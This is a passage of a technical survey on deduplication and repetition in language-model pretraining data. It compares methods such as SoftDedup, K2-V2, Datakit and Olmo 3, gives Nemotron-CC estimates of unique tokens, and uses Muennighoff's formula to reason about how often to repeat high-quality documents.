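SoftDedup improved performance on all 12 tasks and reached the baseline's final perplexity nearly 30,000 steps sooner, in a run of about 76,000 steps. But the comparison with SlimPajama doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats copies, because SlimPajama's developers also cleaned the text in other ways.

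SoftDedup weights text by how predictable it is, not by how many copies exist, so a unique page full of stock phrases gets a low weight and an unusual text can keep a high weight even if it appears twice. In tests by He and colleagues on SlimPajama and RefinedWeb, which already had few duplicates, the method still matched the baseline's perplexity with 26% to 39% fewer training steps. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from favouring less predictable text in general.

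SoftDedup's preference for high-perplexity pages can be risky in a lightly filtered corpus, because random keyword lists also have high perplexity. RedPajama's Common Crawl text had already gone through CCNet, which scores pages with a language model trained on Wikipedia and can remove those with high perplexity. SoftDedup then favoured the higher-perplexity pages among those that remained. The two steps can work together, but without a filter, SoftDedup could increase the kind of spam that harmed FineWeb's globally deduplicated corpus.

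### Repetition by copy count, topic or quality

*K2-V2* removed duplicates globally, then repeated web documents 3 to 10 times if they had originally had copies. For sources outside Common Crawl, it gave a weight of 2 to any document that had appeared more than once. These values were based on judgement, with some guidance from small experiments.

Penedo and colleagues object that such weights favour the most duplicated documents, which are generally of lower quality. This matters little for this mixture. Documents with more than 1,000 duplicates supplied only about 0.01% of its natural English web text, because only one document from each huge cluster is kept and repeated. Documents with any duplicates supplied about 65%, so the weights for small and medium clusters matter far more.

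The best evidence for this kind of repetition is a comparison of TxT360 versions, in which repeating selected documents raised HellaSwag accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points. The comparison isolates the effect of repetition fairly well, but it covers only one benchmark and doesn't show which of the weights helped.

Datakit, the pipeline Held describes, sets the weight of each topic and quality group using small training runs instead of a developer's guess, and doesn't use the original number of copies. But raising a group's weight changes both the content of the mixture and how often the model trains on each document, so the fitted weights don't separate the value of the text from the harm from repeating it. Small runs may also underestimate that harm, since they repeat few documents unless the developer shrinks the document pool in proportion.

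*Olmo 3* also bases repetition on topic and quality. Its developers aimed for little repetition overall and concentrated it in high-quality text. After deduplication, they sampled some of the remaining text more than once. An excellent page with no duplicates in the original data can therefore appear several times in training, whereas it would appear once under the fixed weights in *K2-V2*. As with Datakit, a better score for the whole mixture wouldn't prove that the number of copies was responsible.

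### Whether strict filters replace deduplication

A strict filter removes much of the spam and templated text that deduplication would otherwise reduce. However, filters score each document separately, so they keep every copy of a good page. If good pages also tend to have more copies, strict filtering can make a corpus more repetitive. Developers who filter strictly therefore have more need to control how often good pages repeat.

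In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimated how much unique text remains in several filtered corpora after global MinHash deduplication. The last column is the total divided by the unique amount.

| Corpus | Total tokens | Unique tokens | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 6.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu, larger version | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 4.9 |
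| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 3.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, without synthetic text | 4.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.0 |

These hidden copies matter most in long training runs. Training for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM, which has 3.8 trillion, appears to require about four passes, which Muennighoff and colleagues found almost harmless. But with only 1 trillion unique tokens, the average unique passage would appear 15 times. Under the Muennighoff formula, the run would be worth about 14 trillion tokens of new text if all 3.8 trillion tokens were unique, but only 10 trillion if 1 trillion unique tokens were repeated evenly. The true value may be lower still, because some pages have far more copies than others.

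Corpora filtered by different teams also share duplicate text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes language models for phones and other devices, combines several filtered datasets, including Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The developers removed exact duplicates, then semantic duplicates, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.92 for the latter. The two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly text that occurred in more than one of the datasets derived from Common Crawl.

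A developer who needs more training text can repeat a strictly filtered set or loosen the filter. Su and colleagues favour obtaining more unique text, because filters that remove 90% of the data leave too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) support repetition. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, they found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could give better results than one pass over the dataset it was filtered from, which was ten times as large. This required suitable changes to the training procedure, and it held across compute budgets that differed by several orders of magnitude.

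The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues helps explain how this is possible. By its estimate, ten passes over a dataset are worth 7.8 passes over new text. The smaller set is therefore better if its text is at least about 1.3 times (10/7.8) as useful per token as the larger set's. A filter that selects the best tenth of the web could plausibly achieve that. The formula ignores overfitting, so 1.3 is a minimum.

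Fang and colleagues also found that documents within one dataset differ in value, and that choosing the number of copies for each document produced better datasets for a given number of training tokens. A simple calculation illustrates why. In the same formula, the value of an extra pass falls in proportion to e^(−R/R\*), where R is the number of repeats so far and R\* is about 15. If a document is q times as useful as the best new text available, repeating it is worthwhile until

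q × e^(−R/R\*) = 1, or R = R\* ln q

By this formula, a document 20% more useful than the alternative is worth repeating about 3 times, and one 50% more useful is worth repeating about 6 times. These numbers are probably too high for real documents, because the formula was fitted to whole corpora, and repeating only part of the training text can do much more damage.

Looser filtering may also harm models less than developers expect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares an unfiltered Common Crawl pool of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions and concludes that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. If that also holds for large corpora, adding lower-quality pages could be better than repeating high-quality ones many times. The test provides little evidence about duplicates specifically, because its DCLM version combined deduplication with a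 quality classifier.

Better extraction could reduce the need for either choice. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) uses a language model to read each page's raw HTML and either turn it into training text or discard it, following written instructions about what is useful. From the same pool of Common Crawl data, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models trained on the result predicted held-out text better, needing up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte. A faster version uses small classifiers that agree with the language model on 94.6% of filtering decisions, and it produced Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

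The abstract of that December 2026 paper gives total tokens and doesn't mention duplicates, so the 13.5-fold increase doesn't establish that there is 13.5 times as much distinct content. A more lenient filter accepts more copies as well as more pages. If Atlantic-CC had the same proportion of duplicates as DCLM, about 4.5 trillion of its tokens would be unique. Cleaner extraction could still make deduplication safer. If the model removed the menu from the 2024 capture of the 400-word article without rephrasing the rest, both captures would contain the same text, and the pipeline could keep either one.
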